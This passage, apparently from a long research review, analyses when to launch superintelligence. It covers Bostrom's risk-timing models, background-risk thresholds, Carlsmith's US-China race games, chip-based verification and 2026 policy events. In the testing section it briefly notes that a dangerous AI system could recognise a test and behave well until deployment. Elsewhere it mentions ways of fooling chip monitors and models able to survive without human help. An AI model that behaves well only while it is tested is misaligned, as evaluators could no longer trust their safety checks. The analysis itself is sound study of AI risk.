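Fixing the length of a pause in advance also leaves no room to adjust to what developers learn along the way. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, so Bostrom starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, which range from 1% to 99% and average 50%. Developers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and it fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

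By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. Developers should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. They launch when the estimate is low enough and otherwise keep working. Such tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In the scenario where AGI is already available, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers stop delaying the launch of systems that look safe. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios, but only by about 1% in the first and 3% in the second.

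People should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to evidence, rather than commit to a launch date. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The results also have to show how the system will behave once deployed. In his model, a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail a test, but a system that recognised the test and behaved well until deployment would pass every time. Developers would then become more confident with each result and launch sooner than if they had not tested.

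### If success brings less than 1,400 years

All these results assume that a successful launch quickly makes people live far longer, but a delay in delivering the treatments would change the results little. If people had to wait ten years after the launch for the treatments, the threshold in the example with a 10% yearly fall would move only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because they would face the same wait whenever the launch happened.

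The size of the gain matters much more. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 6.4%, and the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be almost 20 years. But even a small chance of a very long life raises the average a lot. If success had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years, and the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching would still be 79%. People who doubt the 1,400-year figure must therefore think it very unlikely, or care less about distant years, for the first model to favour caution.

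If AI brought only higher incomes, people would have less reason to risk extinction. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer.

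For example, suppose that each year AI runs, it raises incomes by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that people at first value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a permanent 10% rise in spending is worth more to them than avoiding a 1% chance of death. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their yearly spending. Once that multiple reaches ten, running the AI for another year is no longer worthwhile.

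If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, people reach that point after 40 years, having run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they reach it after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Two societies with the same technology could thus make very different choices because they differ over how quickly extra income loses its value.

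Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it lowers death rates, because they would then be trading one risk of death for another. The case for moving quickly therefore depends far more on AI's medical benefits than on the wealth it would create.

### Other ways to live longer

That medicine might also come from weaker AI or ordinary research, which Bostrom accepts would make waiting less harmful. In the scenario with AGI five years away and a 50% risk today, the best pause rises from 16 months to more than six years if death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. Even before the treatments exist, people who were confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years might sensibly put off the launch for 50 years.

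Early AGI could instead make the world more dangerous, for example by helping terrorists make new diseases, and more people would then die during a pause. With a 20% risk today, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause in the same scenario from nine months to about four.

Readers complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimated how likely other life-extending treatments are. The omission matters, especially for people in their twenties and thirties, who have decades to benefit from ordinary medical research. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow. He thinks there is at least a decent chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) already preserves people well enough to be revived, but hardly anyone signs up. He agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to take longer to develop AI.

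### Children, humanity and consent

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view can include these wishes, because people alive today have them, but Bostrom's calculations leave them out.

Bostrom answered that concern for family can favour either delay or haste, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. A grandmother may want delay for the sake of a grandchild who has plenty of time, while her daughter may want haste for the grandmother's sake. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world better, since most of them already use devices they do not understand.

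The answer about families is reasonable, but it does not cover the wish for humanity to continue. Few people have an opposite wish that would offset it. Bostrom said this belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

One reader calculated the effect of a weak version of that wish. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people now alive is eight months away, and they can expect about 1,120 more years on average. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. They would still expect to live about a thousand more years, so even a small concern for humanity's survival favours a much longer delay.

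Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and compared the paper's moral view to that of someone who would kill strangers to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had held this view, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. The comparison is unfair, because a person-affecting view gives equal weight to everyone alive and does not favour the person making the decision. But Habryka is right that the paper's conclusion depends largely on leaving out future people.

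Bostrom would give the view some weight alongside others, as though each moral view had seats in a parliament, but he does not claim that it is correct. He also notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that politicians would regard the end of humanity as a disaster even if everyone now alive lived happily to the end. Habryka's argument is stronger, because small budgets for the distant future show that people discount it, but not that they give it no value.

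Kulveit also raised the question of consent, noting that a heart patient decides whether to have surgery, whereas Bostrom's calculation seems to leave the decision to a planner who maximises everyone's healthy years. Bostrom replied that a patient can use a risk analysis and still make the final choice, and that working out the consequences of a launch does not settle who should decide whether to launch.

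This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy still fails on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, and one who accepts it risks only their own life. A company could launch the AI without asking anyone, and this would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had objected. Someone who would accept a 20% risk for themselves may still think it wrong to impose that risk on eight billion others.

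Another reader pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death. A small group might use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever, and some of their subjects might come to wish they had died. If such a future is likely enough, and delay would make it less likely, people should wait longer than the tables suggest.

### From the best date to a real pause

Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He sets aside future generations and what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether people live in a simulation or digital minds have moral status. He also writes as if someone could choose the date, but in practice nobody controls it.

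An attempt at a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move the work to secret or military projects, or become permanent. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause by a leading developer that has time to spare before its rivals catch up. Such a pause would need no new enforcement and would end by itself, though he notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more of these dangers, and a worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent.

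A pause could become permanent even if nobody wanted that. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Leaders could likewise put off a launch each time the date arrived. If they were always healthy people with decades left to live, each new group could have its own good reasons to wait a little longer, while older and sicker people died.

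## How long a delay is worth when future generations count

People who count future generations seem at first to have even more reason to hurry than those who count only people alive today. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling nearby stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people with lifespans of about a century, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

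The loss in this calculation is people who never exist, rather than deaths, so it matters only to someone who thinks that creating happy lives is good in itself. Bostrom argued that even for such a person, safety matters far more than faster technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that time, so it would be worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

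This reasoning assumes that the value of lives adds up however many there are, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today. It also leaves out the risk that civilisation destroys itself during the delay. Humanity would be very unlikely to survive ten million years of nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so this risk outweighs the benefit of waiting long before the loss of unused stars does.

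### Background risk and the best launch date

Let *b* be the yearly background risk to civilisation, *p* the launch risk and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces *p*. Suppose that a successful launch ends the background risk. If humanity waits *t* years, its chance of reaching a safe future is

e⁻ᵇᵗ × (1 − *p*)

The first factor is the chance that civilisation survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. Waiting a short time *dt* longer lowers the launch risk by *kp* *dt*. It also adds a chance *b* *dt* that civilisation ends first and loses its 1 − *p* chance of success. The gain and the loss are equal when

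*kp* = *b*(1 − *p*), or *p* = *b*/(*b* + *k*)

Humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to this level, according to a 2021 paper by Binder, which Bostrom describes as a "minimalist timing model". This rule matches the threshold for people alive today if civilisation is treated as the patient and its yearly risk falls to zero after the operation.

Suppose launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, so that *k* is about 0.105. If background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 22 years, until launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Waiting raises the chance of a safe future from 90% to almost 97%. If background risk is 1% a year, the threshold is 8.7% and the best wait is only 1.4 years, which is barely better than launching immediately. With the same 1% background risk, the threshold in Bostrom's 2026 model for people alive today is 18.6%. Launch risk is already below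 that at the start, so under that model they should launch at once.

The differences are larger if launch risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for civilisation, background risk 0.1% a year | Best wait for civilisation, background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 170 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
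| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

When safety research is slow, the estimate of background risk can matter as much as the ethics. In the first row, someone who cares about all future generations but thinks civilisation has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year should wait only three months.

Almost all of this background risk comes from people. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. If natural disasters were the only background risk, the best wait in the example with a 10% starting risk would be about 87 years. Better defences against pandemics and fewer nuclear weapons would therefore give humanity more time to make AI safe.

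A single government may also be willing to launch much sooner than humanity should. If it fears a 1% chance each year that war will destroy its country, it could treat that as its background risk and launch when the risk from AI is 8.7%, even though the best threshold for civilisation is 0.9%.

### Carlsmith's threshold

Carlsmith suggests a simpler test that compares the yearly fall in launch risk with the yearly risk of waiting. He puts the average person's chance of dying at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century, rounded up from Ord's estimate of about 6%. By these estimates, continued delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers launch risk by a yearly minimum of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

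In the example with a 10% starting risk, safety work lowers the risk by about one percentage point in the first year. The yearly gain falls to 0.7 points after four years and 0.1 after 22. Carlsmith thinks gains above his threshold would be quite easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. He gives future generations a lot of weight and expects a wise, well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years.

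His conclusion is convincing if launch risk is high, because researchers can probably find some easy improvements early on. It's less convincing if the risk is only 1%, because safety work could then cut it by 0.1 percentage points a year for at most ten years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on the speed of safety research. In its scenario, a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1% and promises to delay each AI milestone by no more than a year, so that rivals cannot catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30. To stay under the risk limit, researchers must halve the danger almost six times, which takes about 17 months if every chip is devoted to safety. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could meet both limits. The scenario's figures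 come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the problem but do not show whether a real regulator could succeed.

Gan also separates the danger of running existing AI models from the danger of building stronger ones. A pause in development prevents only the latter, so existing models still add to the background risk while humanity waits. If they raised that risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, the best wait in the example would drop from 22 years to 12.

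### The assumptions behind the 22 years

Carlsmith notes that the years after a successful launch could still be dangerous. If success only halved the yearly background risk, humanity would gain less from launching and should wait about 29 years instead of 22.

The rule also treats a failed launch as the loss of everything valuable in the future, which Barnett disputes. If a civilisation of AI systems would be half as valuable as the one humanity hopes for, the best wait would be about 16 years. So on an impersonal view, a long delay is worthwhile even if we concede a lot to Barnett.

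The launch date could matter too. If people discount future value by 1% a year, and the future after launch would be vastly better than the present, the discount works like an extra 1% of annual background risk and cuts the best wait from 22 years to about six months. Philosophers who take an impersonal view usually reject such discounting, since it makes a person's welfare count for less merely because they are born later.

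Waiting might instead improve the future. Forethought's two estimators thought that a future without AI takeover would be 30–50% better if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. Even the lower figure is a gain of about 3% a year, which far exceeds a background risk of 0.1%, so waiting would be worthwhile even if launch risk were already zero. But those estimates compared dates on which AI might arrive without intervention, and a government-imposed delay might leave the world in a worse state.

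The calculation gives its strangest result when safety work achieves nothing (*k* = 0). The threshold is then 100%, so by its logic humanity should launch immediately even at a 99% risk. This is because the calculation counts only the chance of reaching a safe future and gives no value to the time before it. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence, and few people would give that up for a 1% chance of something better. People might also find other ways to reduce the background risk in that time.

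### Whether growth makes civilisation safer

Background risk may change as technology improves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if humanity is living through a "time of perils", as the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested, faster progress can make humanity safer by shortening that period.

In their basic model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe, and humanity has to pass through the dangerous levels to reach the safe ones. If passing through the dangerous levels took 100 years, at a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving them. If progress were twice as fast, it would take 50 years and the chance would be about 90%. Stopping at a dangerous level would be the worst choice, because a constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

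This works only if risk falls at some point, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that wealth could bring it down. A poor society has urgent uses for extra income, so it accepts dangerous technologies that make it richer. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra income and has more to lose, so it pays more for safety. Yearly risk could then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling, as pollution sometimes does when countries grow richer.

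Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the theory. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, that version assumed that consumption causes existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technological growth. In the 2024 model, better technology directly raises the risk and governments spend money to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism.

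The benefit of faster growth may be modest. In one example, where yearly risk is 0.1% and technology grows by 2% a year, jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. If a ten-year delay to AI also set general progress back ten years, safety work would have to cut launch risk by about one percentage point to make up for a loss of that size. In the example with a 10% starting risk, ten years of safety work cuts the risk by 6.5 points.

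### When faster progress adds risk

The theory assumes that every kind of progress speeds up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, while safety measures divide the danger by the square of time. The total risk stays finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, growing as time to the power of 1.5, the total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up AI capabilities without speeding up safety research is an uneven acceleration of this kind.

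It also matters whether people are in danger from *having* a technology or from *introducing* it. If progress doubles in speed, humanity spends half as long at each level of technology:

- If the yearly risk stays the same, the total risk halves.
- If the yearly risk doubles because twice as many new technologies arrive each year, the total risk does not change.
- If the yearly risk quadruples because people also have less time to check each one, the total risk doubles.

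Nuclear arsenals pose a threat for as long as they exist, so they fit the first case. Launch risk, which comes mostly from introducing a new AI system, fits the second, or the third if haste leaves less time for safety work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration could increase or reduce risks like this, although a good policy response makes it more likely to help.

Their more optimistic results also depend on governments weighing safety against consumption sensibly. They write that slowing down can reduce total risk if policy fails badly enough and for long enough. They also don't think their theory is an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

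Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. Growth can therefore be too slow or too fast for safety. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping all technological growth, but a much weaker one against delaying superintelligence for ten years while research on vaccines, clean energy and AI safety continues.

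### Ord on advancing progress

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that faster progress may not bring humanity a lasting benefit, even if it makes life better for everyone who experiences it. He imagines every kind of progress, including science, wealth and moral norms, arriving one year earlier. Ord points out that the value of this change depends on when humanity's future ends, whereas economists usually assume it is good because each later year becomes as good as the following one would have been.

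Suppose humanity has five years left, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, for a total of 15. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the end date, advancing progress by a year changes these to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. The total rises by 5 because a year at quality 6 replaces the year at quality 1.

If humanity ends because it discovers a deadly technology, advancing progress also brings that discovery forward by a year. Humanity then gets only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

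Ord does not claim that progress is bad, or that he knows which ending is more likely. He thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually assume that progress continues forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward. Many also discount the future, so losses at the end count for little.

Progress might instead make humanity's future longer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner hope. Ord would welcome a good argument for this but doubts that one can rest on protection against natural disasters, because progress seems to create larger risks than the natural ones it removes. He finds it more promising to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others. If advancing everything would do harm, but advancing moral wisdom and better institutions would do good, then advancing only the rest must do more harm than advancing everything.

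The example implies that delaying AI by a year can be worth something even if the delay doesn't make it any safer. If superintelligence is certain to end humanity whenever it arrives, a year's delay gives people one more year of life. That benefit is tiny compared with that of preventing the catastrophe, so someone with an impersonal view should care much more about whether safety work succeeds than about the extra year.

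### What the two ethical views disagree about

On both views, people should keep waiting as long as the fall in launch risk outweighs the danger of waiting. The views differ on whether that danger is people's own deaths or the end of civilisation, which is much less likely in any one year.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a person-affecting view would give less priority to existential risk if people alive now had no chance of sharing in the distant future. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put their chance of living long enough to share in that future below about 1%. Since it might be extraordinarily good for them, even such a small chance gives them a strong interest in both safety and speed.

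Both views also count against permanently banning superintelligence if it could eventually be launched safely. A ban would deny people alive today medicine that might save them, and it would leave future generations facing background risk forever.

The table shows how both groups fare in the example where launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, with a background risk of 0.1%. It gives two figures for people alive today because the right yearly death rate lies between Bostrom's 2.5% and the current 0.76%.

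| Wait | Humanity's chance of a safe future | Average years left for people alive today, at a 2.5% death rate | Average years left, at a 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 5 years | 93.6% | 1,167 | 1,273 |
| 10 years | 95.6% | 1,061 | 1,262 |
| 22 years | 96.9% | 817 | 1,193 |

The views conflict much less at the lower death rate. A ten-year wait would then leave people alive today about as well off as an immediate launch would, and it would raise humanity's chance of a safe future by more than five percentage points. At the higher rate, people alive today would lose about 200 years of life on average from the same wait.

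### Choosing when unsure

Someone who is unsure which view is right, and weights each by its probability, will nearly always end up giving priority to future generations. In this example, even a 1% chance that the impersonal view is right could justify waiting close to 22 years.

Another option is to look for a compromise that supporters of each view might accept. Most of the benefit to future generations comes early in the wait. The first ten years raise humanity's chance of a safe future by 5.6 percentage points. The next twelve add only 1.3 points, and people alive today would lose between about 70 and 245 years of life on average from that extra wait. A wait of five to ten years therefore looks like a reasonable compromise in this case. But there is no agreed way to compare the years of life that matter on one view with the survival of humanity that matters on the other, so people could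 weigh the same figures differently.

Faster safety research would make a compromise easier by bringing the two best launch dates closer together. If launch risk started at 10% and fell by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best wait would be about a year and a half for people alive today and six years for civilisation, and the gap would shrink from 22 years to less than five.

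## Whether a slowdown could hold

A delay of five to ten years requires everyone who could build superintelligence to hold back for that long, and anyone who doubts that the others will has a reason to keep going. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Carlsmith thinks this description can make the problem look harder than it is.

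### The race between two countries

In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. Each believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

A country's best choice also depends on how much it minds losing. On the scale used here, extinction is worth 0 and a future led by one's own country is worth 100. Carlsmith gives no other values, so the table uses an assumed value for a shared future, halfway between the values of a future led by one's own country and one led by the rival. The table also gives each country an even chance of finishing first if both rush, which is another assumption. The last column is for a government that sees no risk of extinction.

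| What happens | Rival-led future worth 50 | Rival-led future worth 0 | No belief in the risk (rival-led future worth 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 67.5 | 45 | 75 |
| Only your country rushes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the rival rushes | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Both rush | 35 | 25 | 75 |

If a rival-led future is worth 50, a country should rush when its rival rushes (35 is better than 20) but hold back when its rival holds back (67.5 is better than 50). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for hares if they expect the others to leave. With these values, a country should hold back if it is more than about 46% sure that its rival will too.

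If each country thinks a rival-led future would be as bad as extinction, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer slowing together (45) to rushing together (25). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the two countries need an agreement they can enforce. The dilemma arises when they value a rival-led future at less than about 11, which means fear of the rival can matter as much as fear of AI.

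A government that sees no risk will also rush no matter what its rival does, and it gains nothing from an agreement, because it expects 75 with or without one. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 80 from a race and would refuse even a perfectly enforceable deal. A rival that does see the danger should then rush too, so one mistaken government is enough to start a race. A government can also start one by wrongly assuming that its rival will never hold back, and the rival's response will seem to confirm that assumption.

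The incentives could also be better than in a stag hunt. If both countries finished their systems and either system could independently kill everyone, humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.4). With a shared future worth 75, joining the race would be worth 15 and staying out 20.

### Ways to hold back

A developer that is ahead can stop on its own, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This needs no treaty, but a company with a six-month lead can pause for at most six months before losing it. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use, though the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before.

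National regulation can hold back every company in a country at once, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such regulation, because governments exist partly to solve this kind of problem. They already outlaw some research, such as work on chemical weapons, and serious enforcement deters most people. But national regulation does not bind foreign competitors, so an American law would not apply to laboratories in China.

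An agreement between the United States and China would be the most valuable form of restraint, because it would cover the two leading countries and each could bring in its allies. It would also be the hardest to arrange, because each side would have to check that the other was complying.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that rivals might instead restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Carlsmith sees an advantage in this, because it could develop without a treaty, but he thinks it looks dangerously unstable. The threat would stop working once a country could protect its data centres, and carrying it out could start a war. Threats might work better to back up an agreement. Countries could agree to put approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down.

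Fear of American dominance might also lead a rival to attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could reassure other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a penalty for breaking this promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and that a later president may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. But rivals are also unsure whether AI could give anyone such dominance, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Reassurance would also make a slowdown easier, because a country that fears its rival's victory less faces a situation closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma.

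### Chips and algorithms

Most plans for checking compliance with an agreement start with chips, because they are easier to find than researchers or ideas. Peter Barnett of MIRI writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and that most such chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres. A few factories make virtually all the best chips, using equipment from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factories and then check how the data centres used them.

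Ideally, monitoring devices would show that a data centre was running existing models and not training new ones. These devices are still at an early stage, and they would have to withstand tampering by a government. If neither side trusted them, both could disconnect their chips and let the other's inspectors check that they had, but then neither could run existing models either. The START treaties offer some precedent for such intrusive checks, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

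Better algorithms gradually weaken this control. If a leader stops and a secret project has a fraction *s* of the leader's computing power, the project catches up after ln(1/*s*)/ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Peter Barnett reports estimates of *g* from 3 to 60.

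| Secret project's share of computing | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

A pause would probably slow algorithmic research, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed that research up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and maybe quite a bit longer, by controlling chips and tightening the limits as algorithms improved. The longer estimate looks optimistic unless inspectors could find nearly every chip.

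### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, even if governments later wanted it. Peter Barnett grades each by how hard it would be to undo:

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without human help |
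| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; wars or shifts in power that prevent a deal |
| Reversible | Ways of fooling chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal of inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

Building a dangerous model is hard to undo because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Training leaves many copies behind, and the largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor small computer clusters as well as large data centres. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before such a model exists.

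He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Some models may already be close to that. METR guessed that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, matched the best American systems in July. The easiest time to act may therefore have passed, although governments could still limit how much computing power people have for running such models.

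Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. His first steps are fairly cheap: tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, making companies disclose what their models can do, and sharing information with China. *Radical Optionality* criticises precautionary rules for pushing development into countries with less oversight, but also recommends that governments prepare to regulate. Barnett also wants export controls to keep chipmaking in a few countries, but these may make China less willing to cooperate.

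### Technologies that people gave up

Governments have abandoned many technologies that once looked promising. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust. American engineers worked for 15 years on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Such cases are probably more common than people think, because weapons that nobody built are easy to forget. But missiles could do the bomber's job, and the bomber was expensive and useless until it was finished, whereas AI already earns money at every stage of its development.

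Nuclear weapons, like AI, take large, visible facilities to make. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Governments started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Inspections helped, as did American and Soviet promises to protect allies. This is encouraging evidence that countries without a dangerous technology can agree not to acquire it, but it is much less encouraging about the leading countries, which kept their weapons. An AI slowdown would require the leading countries to stop first, before anyone had superintelligence.

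Biological weapons are more like algorithms, because a secret programme can look like ordinary research. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then, as Carlsmith notes, ran a huge secret programme for many years. Nixon had given up little, because the United States could still deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up, so an unverified ban on algorithmic research would be at least as likely to fail. Inspectors would have one advantage over those looking for biological weapons, because AI research still needs large numbers of chips.

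### Washington and Beijing

Neither government accepted the 2026 proposals from companies and their employees to pace AI. Mitchell's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in in July, President Trump said he was "looking at controls" but did not want the United States to "come in second to China". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the push for new rules and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes his reason, that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes that and doubts the danger will race whatever the other side does.

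Others around Trump told the companies to restrain themselves. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, would rather let people sue over harmful products than make companies seek approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that a company which thinks its technology is unsafe can stop, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026) reports. This is a fair challenge to a company that can give up some of its lead. Other companies that followed it would be holding back while their rivals rush, which is the worst outcome in every column of the table above.

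By late November, Trump was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Congress that was divided and inactive in mid-September. By early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) found three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a legal slowdown because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities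 grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed immediately, they would begin in mid-2028, after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

China has been more willing to talk than to slow down. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's Foreign Ministry announced an official dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the announcement gave no time frame and that Washington had made no similar statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did describe a planned "protocol" to keep AI models away from groups such as terrorists, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

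In September the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". In his essay, Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and in July he had asked for tighter controls on chips. Beijing was responding to people who wanted both to slow AI down and to keep China behind, so its answer is weak evidence of how it would treat an offer of equal limits.

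Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington and urged both countries to keep AI under "human control", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. But *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) notes that both had rebuffed calls to slow down. Keeping AI from terrorists is easier to agree on, because neither side has to stop competing. A working channel could still help later, since each side would need some confidence in the other before it slowed down.

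### What the companies have stopped

Companies paused some work in 2026, but never for long. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in and again in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released a successor in November.

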